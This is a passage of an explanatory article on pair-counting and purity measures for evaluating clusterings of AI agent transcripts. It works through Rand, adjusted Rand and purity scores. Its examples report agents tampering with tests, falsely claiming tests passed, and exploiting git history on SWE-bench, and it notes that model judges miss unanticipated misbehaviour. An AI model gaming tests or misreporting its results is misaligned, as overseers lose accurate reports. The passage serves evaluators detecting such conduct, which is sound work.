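# Pair-counting and purity measures for evaluating clusterings of model behaviours

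## What is being grouped and what it is compared with

Cluster analysis sorts items into groups, or clusters, whose members resemble one another more than they resemble the other items. When people already have a grouping of the same items that they trust, they can score the new grouping against it. Pair-counting measures count the pairs of items that both groupings place together or both place apart. Purity is the share of all items whose trusted label is the most common one in their cluster. Both kinds of score are used in statistics and information retrieval, and developers and evaluators of AI systems can apply them to groups of similar model behaviour. The behaviours of most concern are often rare, so a grouping can agree with the trusted labels on nearly every item and still place a serious failure in a large cluster of harmless runs.

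The items being grouped are usually transcripts, which are recorded runs of a model or an agent. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a terminal or a browser. A transcript can hold instructions, the model's replies and reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' output, and data such as timestamps and error codes (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*). Transcripts are often long. For *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 252,557 sessions from two deployed agent products. The average session with one of them, the coding agent Claude Code, contained 52.4 tool calls and had grown to about 62,000 tokens (word fragments) by its last turn.

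### Why evaluators cluster transcripts

Evaluators mostly publish an average pass rate, the fraction of attempts that succeeded. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that this number can hide important nuances when reported alone. An agent that solved the task and an agent that rewrote the tests until they passed may both count as successes. Their transcripts would show the difference, but AISI's evaluations generate thousands of transcripts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the same problem when it searched its own evaluations for cheating, and judged that reviewing every transcript by hand was not feasible (CAISI, 2025). Reading a sample takes less time. Dubois and colleagues advise taking extra transcripts from categories that are rare but important, though evaluators can do this only for categories they already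 know exist.

CAISI had language models do the reading, using a rubric that listed the known cheating risks for each benchmark and included a general "other" category. Checks of this kind depend on what their designers thought of. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents must repair known software faults. Some agents had run `git log`, which lists a project's past changes, and found the official repair there. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge such an action, the model rated it as a routine step in an investigation. It recognised the problem only after they gave it the report that described the loophole. They conclude that nobody can count on model judges to catch a kind of misbehaviour the judges have not been told about, though they do not claim that judges will stay this unreliable.

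*Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report from a security company, adds cases that raise no alarm, such as an agent that exceeds its instructions or repeats the same needless step across thousands of runs. Clustering does not require a list of faults in advance. The analyst receives groups of similar runs, reads a few from each, and only then decides what each group is.

### From transcripts to clusters

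Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the procedure that later systems have followed or varied. Clio is Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its Claude models, at a scale of millions of messages a day. It works in four main steps:

1. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation in answer to a fixed question, for instance what the user wanted done.
2. An embedding model converts the summary into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together.
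3. An algorithm called k-means divides the vectors into *k* clusters, where the analyst chooses *k*.
4. A language model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a description for it.

The third step decides who ends up with whom. The k-means algorithm starts from *k* centre points, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments settle. In doing so it lowers the sum of squared errors,

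SSE = Σ ‖x_i − c_i‖²,

where x_i is the vector of item *i*, c_i is the centre of its cluster, and the sum runs over all items. The result may not be the lowest possible sum, since it depends on the starting points.

Tamkin and colleagues point out that the question given to the summarising model controls which conversations end up near each other. If the question is about the topic, an honest repair of a database and a faked one will probably end up close together. They also found that conversation types form a continuum more than a set of separate clumps, so k-means has to draw some boundaries where no natural ones exist. They call Clio "not useful" for rare patterns such as a single example of extreme misuse. In its ordinary mode, Clio also discards clusters below a minimum size to protect users' privacy, although Anthropic switches that rule off for safety investigations.

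*TraceDance* applied the same pipeline to agents two years later. Min and colleagues took 10,000 sessions from Claude Code and 10,000 from OpenClaw, an agent for general office and personal tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model, wrote one short phrase for each session's domain and another for its type of task. The researchers embedded the phrases, ran k-means with *k* = 20 separately on domains and task types, and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, name the clusters and check that they were coherent. The average cluster holds at least 500 sessions, which is fine for mapping what people use agents for. To find undesirable behaviour, the researchers instead had the cheap model extract suspected faults from the sessions and the stronger one group equivalent findings, then picked out recurring families by hand. One of the 28 families they kept for evaluation is claiming that tests passed when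 no test had run.

Other systems use a different unit or algorithm. Dar's Taxi embeds the individual steps of a run without summarising them first, then assigns each step to its nearest centre. Zhong and colleagues also work with single actions, but they summarise each one before embedding it, because raw text tends to cluster by the software project an agent is working on. They then plot the actions on a two-dimensional map, where a reviewer looks for regions with far more actions from one model than from the others.

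*OmicsBench* (2026), a bioinformatics benchmark, groups written descriptions of failures using HDBSCAN, which forms clusters where items lie densely and leaves the rest unassigned. The minimum cluster size was 60, so a failure mode with fewer cases could not have its own cluster. HDBSCAN produced 15 clusters containing 54% of the failed attempts, and three of those clusters captured no failure of the agents.

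A failure mode here means a recurring kind of failure with a shared cause or pattern. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a method for diagnosing agent failures, is based on the observation that different tasks can expose the same error and that similar-looking failures can have different causes. An algorithm that works from the wording of summaries can use only surface similarity, which need not match the failure modes.

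### Behaviour profiles

Some researchers avoid this dependence on wording and describe each item by its results. A behaviour profile is a row of numbers that records how a model acts, or how a set of models fares on one task. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) builds the second kind. It records whether each of 18 models passed or failed each of 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, in a matrix with a row for each task and a column for each model. It then keeps only the 1,253 tasks that at least one of the leading models failed. If the same five models fail an algebra problem and a programming exercise, and the other thirteen pass both, the two tasks have identical profiles even though their texts have nothing in common.

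Many cells had no result, because twelve of the models had no data on three of the benchmarks. Saban filled each gap with the average for that model, scaled every row to length one, and joined it to a vector for the text of the task:

z = [α · z_text, (1 − α) · z_profile], with α = 0.1.

The profile thus gets most of the weight. The text is still needed to separate tasks that every model fails, because these have the same profile whatever went wrong in each. Saban reduced the combined vectors to 30 dimensions, clustered them with HDBSCAN, and had GPT-5.4 name each cluster from five examples. A cluster in his results is a set of tasks that the same models tend to fail, while a cluster in Clio is a set of conversations with similar summaries. The same scores apply to both because they require only a cluster for each item.

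### Internal and external measures

Fränti (2026), in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, distinguishes internal from external validation. An internal measure uses only the items and the distances between them. The sum of squared errors is one, and the silhouette is another in common use. For a single item, let *a* be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and *b* its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The item's silhouette is

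s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which approaches 1 when the item sits well inside its cluster and drops below 0 when it lies closer to another one. The score for the grouping is the mean over all items.

Internal measures are attractive because they need no labels. Fränti objects that they cannot show whether the grouping found the correct structure, or whether a correct structure exists. Their scores can also rise when an algorithm leaves out items that are hard to cluster. In Saban's comparison of settings, giving the text more weight (α = 0.3) raised the silhouette from 0.119 to 0.28, but it left 23.7% of the tasks in no cluster, up from 3.0%. A more basic problem is that internal measures can miss rare failures. If an agent's false report of success leads to a summary that reads like any other success, the summary's vector lies among the successes, and a grouping that puts it there gets a good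 silhouette.

*CALLIOPE* (2026), a system that analyses AI use without embeddings, has a model judge clusters instead of measuring distances. Its "intruder" test gives the model several conversation summaries, all but one from the same cluster, and asks for the odd one out. This test also needs no labels and is a sensible way to check that a cluster has a theme. It would seldom catch a handful of strange transcripts among several hundred ordinary ones, because most samples would contain none of them.

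An external measure compares the grouping with reference labels. Each label defines a reference class, the set of items that the labeller, a person or a model, thinks should be together. Labellers can disagree. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so "cluster 3" has no predefined matching class, and the number of clusters may differ from the number of classes. Only an external measure can show that a grouping has lost a known failure mode, and only if the labels include that failure mode as a class.

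### The contingency table and a worked example

External measures start from a contingency table with reference classes as rows and clusters as columns. The cell n_ij holds the number of items of class *i* in cluster *j*. The row totals are the class sizes, the column totals are the cluster sizes, and the cells add up to the total number of items. Fränti notes that a program can fill the table in a single pass, since each item adds one to one cell. The Rand index, purity and related measures are computed from these counts alone, so they don't depend on distances, cluster names or the seriousness of each class.

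To compare the measures, suppose an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts of a coding agent and has labelled all of them correctly. In 700 the agent completed the task in the ordinary way. In 280 it failed and openly reported the failure. In the remaining 20 it tampered with the tests and reported success. CAISI found similar behaviour in real agents, which disabled assertions (the checks inside a test) or added code written only to satisfy the tests. The tampering class has a prevalence (its share of all items) of 2%, about the same as that of `git log` actions in one of the *Hodoscope* case studies (79 of 4,006).

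Grouping 1 has two clusters and puts all the tampering in with the ordinary completions.

| Reference class | Cluster A | Cluster B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary completion | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Reported failure | 0 | 280 | 280 |
| Test tampering | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The tampering class is *merged*, meaning it sits inside the cluster of a larger class. This is likely when the summarising model accepts the agent's closing message without checking it. The cluster's name probably won't indicate tampering either. If the naming model reads ten transcripts drawn at random from the 720, there is a 75% chance that none involves tampering.

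Grouping 2 has four clusters. It isolates the tampering but splits the ordinary completions in half, perhaps because half of them added features and half fixed bugs.

| Reference class | Cluster A | Cluster B | Cluster C | Cluster D | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary completion | 350 | 350 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Reported failure | 0 | 0 | 280 | 0 | 280 |
| Test tampering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
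| Total | 350 | 350 | 280 | 20 | 1,000 |

Here the ordinary class is *split*, meaning that it is divided among clusters that contain only ordinary transcripts. An analyst has one more cluster to read than necessary but finds every case of tampering in one place. K-means does not reach this result easily. Dividing a cluster into parts of *p* and *q* items lowers the sum of squared errors by pq/(p + q) times the squared distance between the centres of the parts. In a cluster of 720 items, that factor is about 19 for separating 20 items from the rest and 180 for cutting the cluster in half. Isolating 20 tampering transcripts therefore lowers the error more only if their centre is more than about three times as far from the centre of the ordinary ones as the centres of the two halves are from each other.

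Grouping 3 has two clusters again, with tampering in both.

| Reference class | Cluster A | Cluster B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary completion | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Reported failure | 0 | 280 | 280 |
| Test tampering | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 714 | 286 | 1,000 |

The tampering class is now *scattered*, meaning that its runs are spread over clusters that other classes dominate. The six in cluster B might be runs in which the agent hit many errors in a row before it tampered with the tests, so their summaries read like those of failed runs. An analyst who finds tampering in cluster A and searches only there will count 14 cases and miss the six in cluster B.

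## Counting pairs: the Rand index and its correction for chance

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so pair-counting measures look at whether pairs of transcripts are grouped together. Rand (1971) proposed scoring a clustering by the fraction of pairs on which it agrees with the reference classes, meaning that the two transcripts are together in both or separate in both. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022) report in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices* that most external measures still count pairs, and that researchers most often choose the adjusted version of Rand's index.

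### The four kinds of pair

A set of *n* items contains N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 1,000 transcripts in the worked example form 499,500 pairs. Each pair is together in both the reference and the grouping, together only in the reference, together only in the grouping, or apart in both. Pairs together only in the reference are transcripts of the same class in different clusters, while pairs together only in the grouping are transcripts of different classes in the same cluster.

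All four counts follow from the contingency table. A cell with n_ij transcripts contains n_ij(n_ij − 1)/2 pairs, and each of them is together in both. The same expression applied to a row total gives the pairs inside a reference class, and applied to a column total it gives the pairs inside a cluster. Three sums are therefore enough:

T = the sum of n_ij(n_ij − 1)/2 over all cells (pairs together in both),

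P = the same sum over the row totals (pairs together in the reference),

Q = the same sum over the column totals (pairs together in the grouping).

The reference classes have 700, 280 and 20 members, so P = 244,650 + 39,060 + 190 = 283,900. Grouping 1 puts the 20 tampering runs in with the 700 ordinary completions, so its clusters have 720 and 280 members and Q = 258,840 + 39,060 = 297,900. Each class falls entirely in one cell, so T equals P.

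| Kind of pair | Formula | Grouping 1 |
|---|---|---:|
| Together in both | T | 283,900 |
| Together only in the reference | P − T | 0 |
| Together only in the grouping | Q − T | 14,000 |
| Apart in both | N − P − Q + T | 201,600 |
| All pairs | N | 499,500 |

The 14,000 disagreements are the 20 tampering runs, each paired with all 700 ordinary completions. They make up 2.8% of the pairs.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of items. The 252,557 agent sessions that Min and colleagues collected would form about 32 billion pairs. A program doesn't have to list them, because it needs only the table. Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2019) prove in *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices* that the running time of any pair-counting measure grows only in proportion to the number of items.

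### Scores built from the four counts

The Rand index is the share of all pairs on which the reference and the grouping agree. There are P + Q − 2T disagreeing pairs, so

RI = 1 − (P + Q − 2T)/N.

For Grouping 1, the Rand index is 1 − 14,000/499,500 = 0.972. This is the probability that the grouping correctly places two randomly chosen transcripts together or apart.

The Rand index combines two kinds of error that an evaluator may want to measure separately. Wallace described a score for each in 1983. Pair recall, T/P, is the share of the reference's pairs that the grouping keeps together, and pair precision, T/Q, is the share of the grouping's pairs that belong together. Grouping 1 has a recall of 1, because it separates no two transcripts of the same class, and a precision of 0.953. Neither score is sufficient alone, because putting all 1,000 transcripts in one cluster gives perfect recall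 and cutting every class into clusters of two gives perfect precision.

Several older indices combine the two:

- Pair F1, or the Dice index, is their harmonic mean, 2T/(P + Q).
- The Fowlkes-Mallows index, from 1983, is their geometric mean, T/√(PQ).
- The Jaccard index, which dates from a 1912 study of alpine plants, is T/(P + Q − T), the pairs together in both as a share of the pairs together in at least one.

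Grouping 1 scores 0.976 on pair F1 and Fowlkes-Mallows and 0.953 on Jaccard. Pair F1 and Jaccard always rank groupings in the same order, since J = F1/(2 − F1), so reporting both adds little. The Rand index counts a pair that is apart in both clusterings as a full agreement, while these three measures ignore such pairs.

### Why the Rand index crowds towards 1

The Rand index gives credit for pairs that both groupings keep apart, which inflates the score when there are many clusters. Suppose the reference has 20 classes of equal size, and the transcripts are assigned at random to 20 clusters of equal size. Two transcripts have roughly a 5% chance of sharing a class and, independently, a 5% chance of sharing a cluster. They are apart in both groupings with probability 0.95² = 0.9025 and together in both with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The expected Rand index of this random clustering is the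 sum, 0.905. With 100 classes and 100 clusters, it would be 0.980.

Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, derive the general case. For two random groupings of a large set, one with K clusters and the other with L, the expected index is approximately

1/(KL) + (1 − 1/K)(1 − 1/L),

which approaches 1 as the numbers of clusters grow.

Real groupings show the same effect. Gösgens and colleagues tested clustering algorithms for a large news aggregator, which groups articles about the same event. They labelled a small fraction of the articles by hand. One algorithm had a Rand index of 0.9915 but a Jaccard index of only 0.433, which means that about 98.5% of the pairs were separated in both the hand labels and the algorithm's output. Two articles picked at random are almost never about the same event, so any algorithm that makes small clusters easily gets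 those pairs right.

Warrens and van der Hoef give a milder example with 336 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*. The proteins belong to eight classes, and k-means divided them into four clusters. Of the 56,280 pairs of proteins, 36,567 were apart in both the classes and the clusters. The Rand index was 0.89, higher than both pair recall (0.88) and pair precision (0.75). They explain this by writing the Rand index as a weighted average of four shares: recall, precision, and the equivalents of these two for pairs that are apart. The last two are usually higher and have larger weights. They conclude that in practice the index will usually lie between 0.70 and 1.00.

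The worked example has a high Rand index for a different reason. Its ordinary class is so large that 57% of all pairs are together in the reference, and only 40% are apart in both the reference and Grouping 1. Most of the agreement comes from pairs of ordinary completions that Grouping 1 also keeps together. A high value may therefore mean that the grouping separated many unrelated things or that it kept one big class together, and it can do either without finding anything rare.

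The index also favours large or small clusters depending on the class sizes. Giving each of 1,000 transcripts its own cluster reveals nothing about them, and neither does putting them all in a single cluster. If the reference has 20 equal classes, the first grouping scores 0.951 and the second 0.049. With the class sizes of the worked example, the second scores higher, at 0.568 against 0.432.

### Deriving the adjusted Rand index

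To correct for chance, we calculate how much agreement a random grouping would have had and measure only the agreement beyond that. Hubert and Arabie gave the correction its standard form in 1985. "Random" can be defined in different ways, but the usual version keeps the class and cluster sizes fixed and randomises only which transcripts go in which cluster. Grouping 1, for example, would still have clusters of 720 and 280 transcripts, but the transcripts in each would be chosen at random.

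Take any two transcripts. After the shuffle they share a cluster with probability Q/N, because Q of the N pairs of seats lie on the same side. The reference contains P pairs that belong together. The expected number that are still together after the shuffle is therefore

E = P × Q/N.

For Grouping 1 this comes to 283,900 × 297,900/499,500, or about 169,317. Assigning the transcripts at random to clusters of the same sizes would, on average, keep 60% of the reference's pairs together.

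The next step is to convert shared pairs into disagreements. The observed number of disagreements is P + Q − 2T, and shuffling changes T but neither P nor Q. The expected number is therefore P + Q − 2E. The adjusted Rand index compares the two:

ARI = 1 − (P + Q − 2T)/(P + Q − 2E).

Grouping 1 has 14,000 disagreements, whereas chance would have produced about 243,166, so ARI = 1 − 14,000/243,166 = 0.942. A perfect grouping has no disagreements and scores 1. A grouping with as many disagreements as the average shuffle scores 0, and one with more scores below 0. Putting everything in one cluster, or giving each transcript its own cluster, now scores exactly 0 whatever the class sizes are.

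Textbooks usually reach the same result through a general recipe, which works for any score S that has a maximum of 1:

adjusted S = (S − expected S)/(1 − expected S).

For Grouping 1 the expected Rand index is 0.513, and (0.972 − 0.513)/(1 − 0.513) again gives 0.942. The other scores need the correction too. Under the same shuffle, the expected pair F1 and Fowlkes-Mallows index are both about 0.582, so an uncorrected F1 of 0.6 would be barely better than chance here.

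Correcting pair F1 in this way also produces the ARI, even though F1 gives no credit to pairs that are apart in both clusterings and the Rand index does. Sundqvist, Chiquet and Rigaill (2020) explain in *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index* that, once the cluster sizes are fixed, the number of pairs apart in both depends only on T, so counting them adds no information about how well the items match. They would drop those pairs from the definition and keep only T/N, the share of pairs together in both, before subtracting the chance term. The ARI therefore removes the automatic credit that pushes the Rand index towards 1.

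A negative ARI is harder to interpret than a positive one because the index has no fixed lower limit. Gösgens and colleagues point out that its value at complete disagreement depends on the pair counts. If one grouping scores −0.1 on one set of transcripts and another scores −0.2 on a different set, both are worse than the average shuffle, but the second is not necessarily twice as bad.

### The two adjusted Wallace indices

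The recipe also works on pair recall and pair precision separately. Their expected values under the shuffle are Q/N and P/N. After a little rearranging, the adjusted versions are

adjusted recall = (T − E)/(P − E),

adjusted precision = (T − E)/(Q − E).

The two fractions have the same numerator. The harmonic mean of x/y and x/z is 2x/(y + z), so their harmonic mean is

2(T − E)/(P + Q − 2E),

which is the ARI in another form. Warrens and van der Hoef use this identity to take the ARI apart.

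In Grouping 1, adjusted recall is 1 and adjusted precision is 0.891. You can't tell from their harmonic mean, 0.942, which one was imperfect. For the *E. coli* proteins, adjusted recall is 0.83, adjusted precision is 0.65 and the ARI is 0.73. Low precision was unavoidable for these proteins because four clusters can't separate eight classes.

Reporting pairwise precision and recall alongside the ARI is useful and takes no extra work. High recall with lower precision indicates that the clusters are too coarse, and the reverse indicates that they are too fine. These measures don't show which class was affected, because each is an average over all pairs, weighted roughly by the square of class or cluster size.

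### Scores for the three groupings

The disagreements in Grouping 2 are the 350 × 350 = 122,500 pairs of ordinary completions that it separates. Grouping 3 splits the tampering runs 14 to six, so it separates 14 × 6 = 84 pairs of them. It also wrongly puts 14 × 700 + 6 × 280 = 11,480 pairs in the same cluster.

| | Grouping 1 (merged) | Grouping 2 (isolated, ordinary class split) | Grouping 3 (scattered) |
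|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Together in both | 283,900 | 161,400 | 283,816 |
| Together only in the reference | 0 | 122,500 | 84 |
| Together only in the grouping | 14,000 | 0 | 11,480 |
| Apart in both | 201,600 | 215,600 | 204,120 |
| Rand index | 0.972 | 0.755 | 0.977 |
| Pair recall | 1.000 | 0.569 | 0.9997 |
| Pair precision | 0.953 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Pair F1 | 0.976 | 0.725 | 0.980 |
| Jaccard | 0.953 | 0.569 | 0.961 |
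| Fowlkes-Mallows | 0.976 | 0.754 | 0.980 |
| Expected shared pairs, E | 169,317 | 91,735 | 167,837 |
| Adjusted recall | 1.000 | 0.363 | 0.999 |
| Adjusted precision | 0.891 | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.942 | 0.532 | 0.953 |

Someone looking for tampering would rank Grouping 2 first and Grouping 3 last. Grouping 1 comes second because an analyst who notices one case of tampering can find the rest in the same cluster. The Rand index, F1, Jaccard, Fowlkes-Mallows and the ARI all rank the groupings in the opposite order.

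Scattering scores higher than merging because six of the tampering runs went into the smaller failure cluster. A tampering run is wrongly paired with 700 others in the ordinary cluster but only 280 in the failure cluster, so moving six of them removes 6 × 420 = 2,520 wrong pairs. The move also separates 84 pairs that belong together. The chance correction doesn't account for which pairs matter. It only stretches the scale, so that 0.755 becomes 0.532 and 0.972 becomes 0.942.

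Even the separate recall score barely changes when the tampering runs are scattered. Grouping 3 separates 84 of the 190 pairs of these runs (44%), but overall pair recall falls by only 0.0003. An evaluator who read only the summary scores would see Grouping 3 as a slightly better version of Grouping 1.

### What counts as a random grouping

The shuffle with fixed sizes is only one model of chance. Gates and Ahn call it the permutation model and object that clustering algorithms rarely hold cluster sizes fixed. K-means, for example, fixes the number of clusters but not their sizes. They consider two alternatives, in which all groupings are equally likely, either among those with the same number of clusters or among those with any number.

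A two-sided comparison treats both groupings as random, while a one-sided comparison keeps the reference fixed and randomises only the grouping under test. The one-sided version suits an evaluator with trusted labels. Under the permutation model, both give the same result.

For a one-sided comparison, a single formula covers all three models. Let *s* be the probability that a random grouping puts two given items together. Then

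expected RI = s × P/N + (1 − s) × (1 − P/N).

The permutation model has s = Q/N. With K clusters of any size, *s* is close to 1/K when there are many items, because nearly all ways of dividing a large set into K clusters make them about equal. If any grouping is allowed, *s* is roughly ln(n)/n, less than 0.01 for 1,000 transcripts. For the worked example the choice hardly matters:

| Model of chance | Grouping 1 | Grouping 2 | Grouping 3 |
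|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cluster sizes fixed (the usual ARI) | 0.942 | 0.532 | 0.953 |
| Number of clusters fixed, one-sided | 0.944 | 0.541 | 0.954 |
| Any grouping, one-sided | 0.951 | 0.568 | 0.959 |

The choice of random model matters more when the cluster sizes are very uneven. Suppose 30% of all pairs are together in the reference, and an algorithm returns five clusters, one so big that 90% of all pairs are together. The permutation model gives an expected Rand index of 0.34, because every random grouping in that model also has the giant cluster. If only the number of clusters is fixed, the expected value is 0.62. A Rand index of 0.40 would then give an adjusted score of 0.09 under the first model and −0.58 under the second.

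Gates and Ahn found such reversals in real data. They applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the closest clusters, to 35 studies of gene activity in cancer, each with 22 to 248 tissue samples. In seven studies, the usual ARI was above 0 but the one-sided version with a fixed number of clusters was below 0. In three others, the reverse was true. In some of these reversals the usual ARI was above 0.4, a value few readers would suspect of being worse than chance.

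In another test, they ran k-means 400 times on 1,797 handwritten digits, always with ten clusters. Nearly every run produced a different set of cluster sizes. The two adjusted scores were strongly correlated, but most runs changed rank when the random model changed, and the lists of the ten best runs differed. An evaluator who picks the best of many runs could therefore end up with a different grouping because of a software library's default setting.

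Gates and Ahn advise fixing in the random model whatever the algorithm fixes, and using a one-sided comparison when there is a reference clustering. For k-means, the random model should therefore fix the number of clusters. HDBSCAN, the density-based method that Saban used, fixes neither the number of clusters nor their sizes, so the closest of the three models is the one that allows any grouping, although Gates and Ahn call it an extreme case. They also concede that giving every grouping equal probability may be unrealistic, since many systems have a few large clusters and many small ones. This matters for transcripts because, if most runs are ordinary, a random grouping with clusters of nearly equal size is an odd baseline.

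### Whether cluster sizes should affect the score

Gösgens and colleagues start from a different principle, which they call a constant baseline. Roughly, an index should not prefer one grouping to another merely because its clusters are larger or smaller. They consider this the most important property they examine. The Rand index lacks it, as the single-cluster and one-transcript-per-cluster groupings above illustrate. The usual ARI has it because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the grouping's cluster sizes.

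In one of Gates and Ahn's experiments, a random process reassigned 1,000 items among 50 clusters and made the cluster sizes more and more unequal. The usual ARI stayed near 0 throughout, while the version with only the number of clusters fixed fell as the inequality grew. Gates and Ahn consider the usual ARI's steady score a limitation, because it can't distinguish random groupings with drastically different cluster sizes. Someone who wants a constant baseline would consider it correct, because the groupings were all random and should get the same score.

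Another drawback of the alternative chance models is that they can leave the Rand index's ranking of clusterings unchanged. Suppose an evaluator compares several k-means runs, all with the same number of clusters, against one reference. If the model fixes only the number of clusters, the chance term is the same for every run, so the corrected scores rank the runs exactly as the plain Rand index does. The correction gives the scale a meaningful zero but doesn't remove the Rand index's preference for certain cluster sizes. The model that allows any grouping preserves the order even when the number of clusters differs.

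The news aggregator offers a little evidence about which order is better. Gösgens and colleagues compared two candidate algorithms, of which the first had the higher Rand index (0.9915 against 0.9901) and the second had the higher ARI (0.621 against 0.600). They then tried both on real users, who preferred the second. A correction that allowed any grouping would have kept the Rand order and chosen the first.

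This was one experiment with two algorithms, and chance correction alone does not explain the result. Adjusted mutual information, a corrected score based on entropy, was also higher for the algorithm that users liked less, while the uncorrected Jaccard index was higher for the one they preferred. Still, the setting resembles the search for failures more than most tests of clustering do, because when the aggregator merged two events, readers might never see one of them.

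Gösgens and colleagues found that only two of the pair-counting measures they examined had every property on their list except being a distance. One is an index by Sokal and Sneath. The other is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns of zeros and ones, with one row for every pair of items. One column records whether the pair is together in the reference, and the other records whether it is together in the grouping. This coefficient equals the geometric mean of adjusted recall and adjusted precision, while the ARI is their harmonic mean.

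The ARI and the correlation coefficient are closely related. When the same team compared eight clustering algorithms on 16 public data sets, these measures differed on which of two algorithms was better in 8.3% of cases, while the ARI and variation of information, an entropy-based measure, differed in 37.6%. For the three groupings of transcripts, the correlation is 0.944, 0.602 and 0.954, so Grouping 2 scores poorly on this measure too.

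Evaluators of transcript groupings have reason to keep the usual ARI as their main score, since it has a constant baseline and other researchers can compare it with their own scores. If a score is close to 0, or if the choice between two groupings depends on a small difference, evaluators should check the result under a second model of chance.

### Small sets of models

Sundqvist and colleagues also object that an ARI computed with fixed cluster sizes describes only the items at hand. Evaluators usually want to know how a method would do on further runs from the same agent, which requires treating the items as a sample. Sundqvist and colleagues use a multinomial model that draws each item independently, with a set probability for each combination of class and cluster, so the sizes vary from sample to sample.

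Morey and Agresti tried to correct the Rand index for chance in 1984, but they treated the expected value of a square as the square of the expected value, which is generally wrong. Sundqvist and colleagues fix this error and find that the usual chance term is also slightly biased. The usual term multiplies the share of pairs placed together in the reference by the share placed together in the grouping, which amounts to matching every pair with every pair. Some of these matched pairs share an item, which biases the estimate of chance agreement when the grouping is related to the reference. The corrected term uses only matches between pairs with no item in common.

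The bias is zero when the grouping is unrelated to the reference, and it never exceeds 8/n for n items. In simulations it was typically below 0.01 with more than 64 items, and it is negligible for thousands of transcripts. It may matter when the items are models, each described by a behaviour profile, because there may be only a few dozen. Saban had results for 18 models. Clustering those models instead of the tasks would give an upper limit of 8/18 = 0.44, which is too high to rule out a large bias.

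The actual bias is usually far smaller than that limit. Take 24 models, of which 20 act in the ordinary way and four share a failure mode. A grouping puts two of the four in a cluster of their own and leaves the other two among the ordinary models. The reference then has 196 pairs together, the grouping has 232, and 192 are together in both, out of 276. The usual ARI is 0.553. With the unbiased chance term in the same formula it is 0.572. The chance term itself moved by only 0.008 as a share of all pairs, but rescaling more than doubled the effect. (Sundqvist and colleagues measure the bias before rescaling, so their figure of 0.01 is not a limit on the error in a published ARI.)

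If the grouping had put three of the four failing models together instead of two, the usual ARI would have been 0.784. Moving that one model raises the ARI by 0.23, about twelve times the bias. In the transcript example, merging all 20 tampering runs with the ordinary completions lowered it by 0.058. The same ARI thus means very different things for 24 models and 1,000 transcripts. With only 24 models, it is easier to print the contingency table so readers can see which ones were misplaced.

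## Purity, BCubed and other measures from information retrieval

Pair counts give the largest classes most of the weight because the number of pairs grows with the square of class size. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of how to search large document collections, have developed measures that weight each item equally. These measures use the same contingency table but differ a good deal in how they treat small classes.

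### Purity

To compute purity, give every cluster the label of its most common class and count the transcripts that the labels fit:

purity = (1/n) × the sum, over clusters, of the largest n_ij in each cluster.

Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, part of the 2008 textbook by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, has an example with 17 items in three clusters. The most common class in each cluster has five, four and three members respectively, so purity is (5 + 4 + 3)/17 ≈ 0.71. Strehl (2002), in *External (model-free, semi-supervised) Quality*, interprets purity as the accuracy of a classifier that assigns every item to the most common class in its cluster.

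In Grouping 1, the 700 ordinary completions dominate cluster A and the 280 reported failures fill cluster B. Purity is therefore 980/1,000 = 0.980, and the missing 0.020 comes from the tampering class. A class that is never the most common in any cluster lowers purity only by its share of the items. Five failure modes that each make up 1% of the items could all disappear into larger clusters, and purity would still be 0.95. Purity is the same whether the lost class is in one cluster or several, so Grouping 3, which scatters the tampering runs over two clusters, also scores 0.980.

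The other fault is that purity rises as clusters get smaller, reaching 1 when every transcript has its own cluster. The textbook therefore advises against using purity to weigh the quality of a clustering against its number of clusters. The effect starts long before that extreme. If someone pairs the 1,000 transcripts at random, about 57% of the 500 pairs will match in class, and the expected purity is 0.784. A single cluster containing everything scores 0.700, which is the lowest possible purity for these transcripts because the ordinary completions always supply at least 700 matches. A purity of 0.8 is therefore close to worthless here, although it would be respectable with 20 equal classes.

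### Inverse purity and the class-to-cluster F-measure

Inverse purity swaps the roles of classes and clusters. It takes the largest number of members that each reference class has in any one cluster, adds up these numbers, and divides by n. Grouping 1 scores 1.000 because every class sits in a single cluster. Grouping 2 scores 0.650 because its best cluster for ordinary completions has only 350 of the 700. Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues (2009) point out in *A comparison of Extrinsic Clustering Evaluation Metrics based on Formal Constraints* that inverse purity does not penalise mixing classes, so a single cluster containing every item gets a perfect score.

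Not all authors use the names the same way. Fränti describes purity as a match from the reference classes to the clusters, which is called inverse purity here. For Grouping 2, one definition gives 1.000 and the other gives 0.650, so a published purity score should come with its formula.

The class-to-cluster F-measure combines both directions. For class *i* and cluster *j*, precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the class, and recall is the share of the class that the cluster contains. Their harmonic mean is

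F(i, j) = 2n_ij / (size of class *i* + size of cluster *j*).

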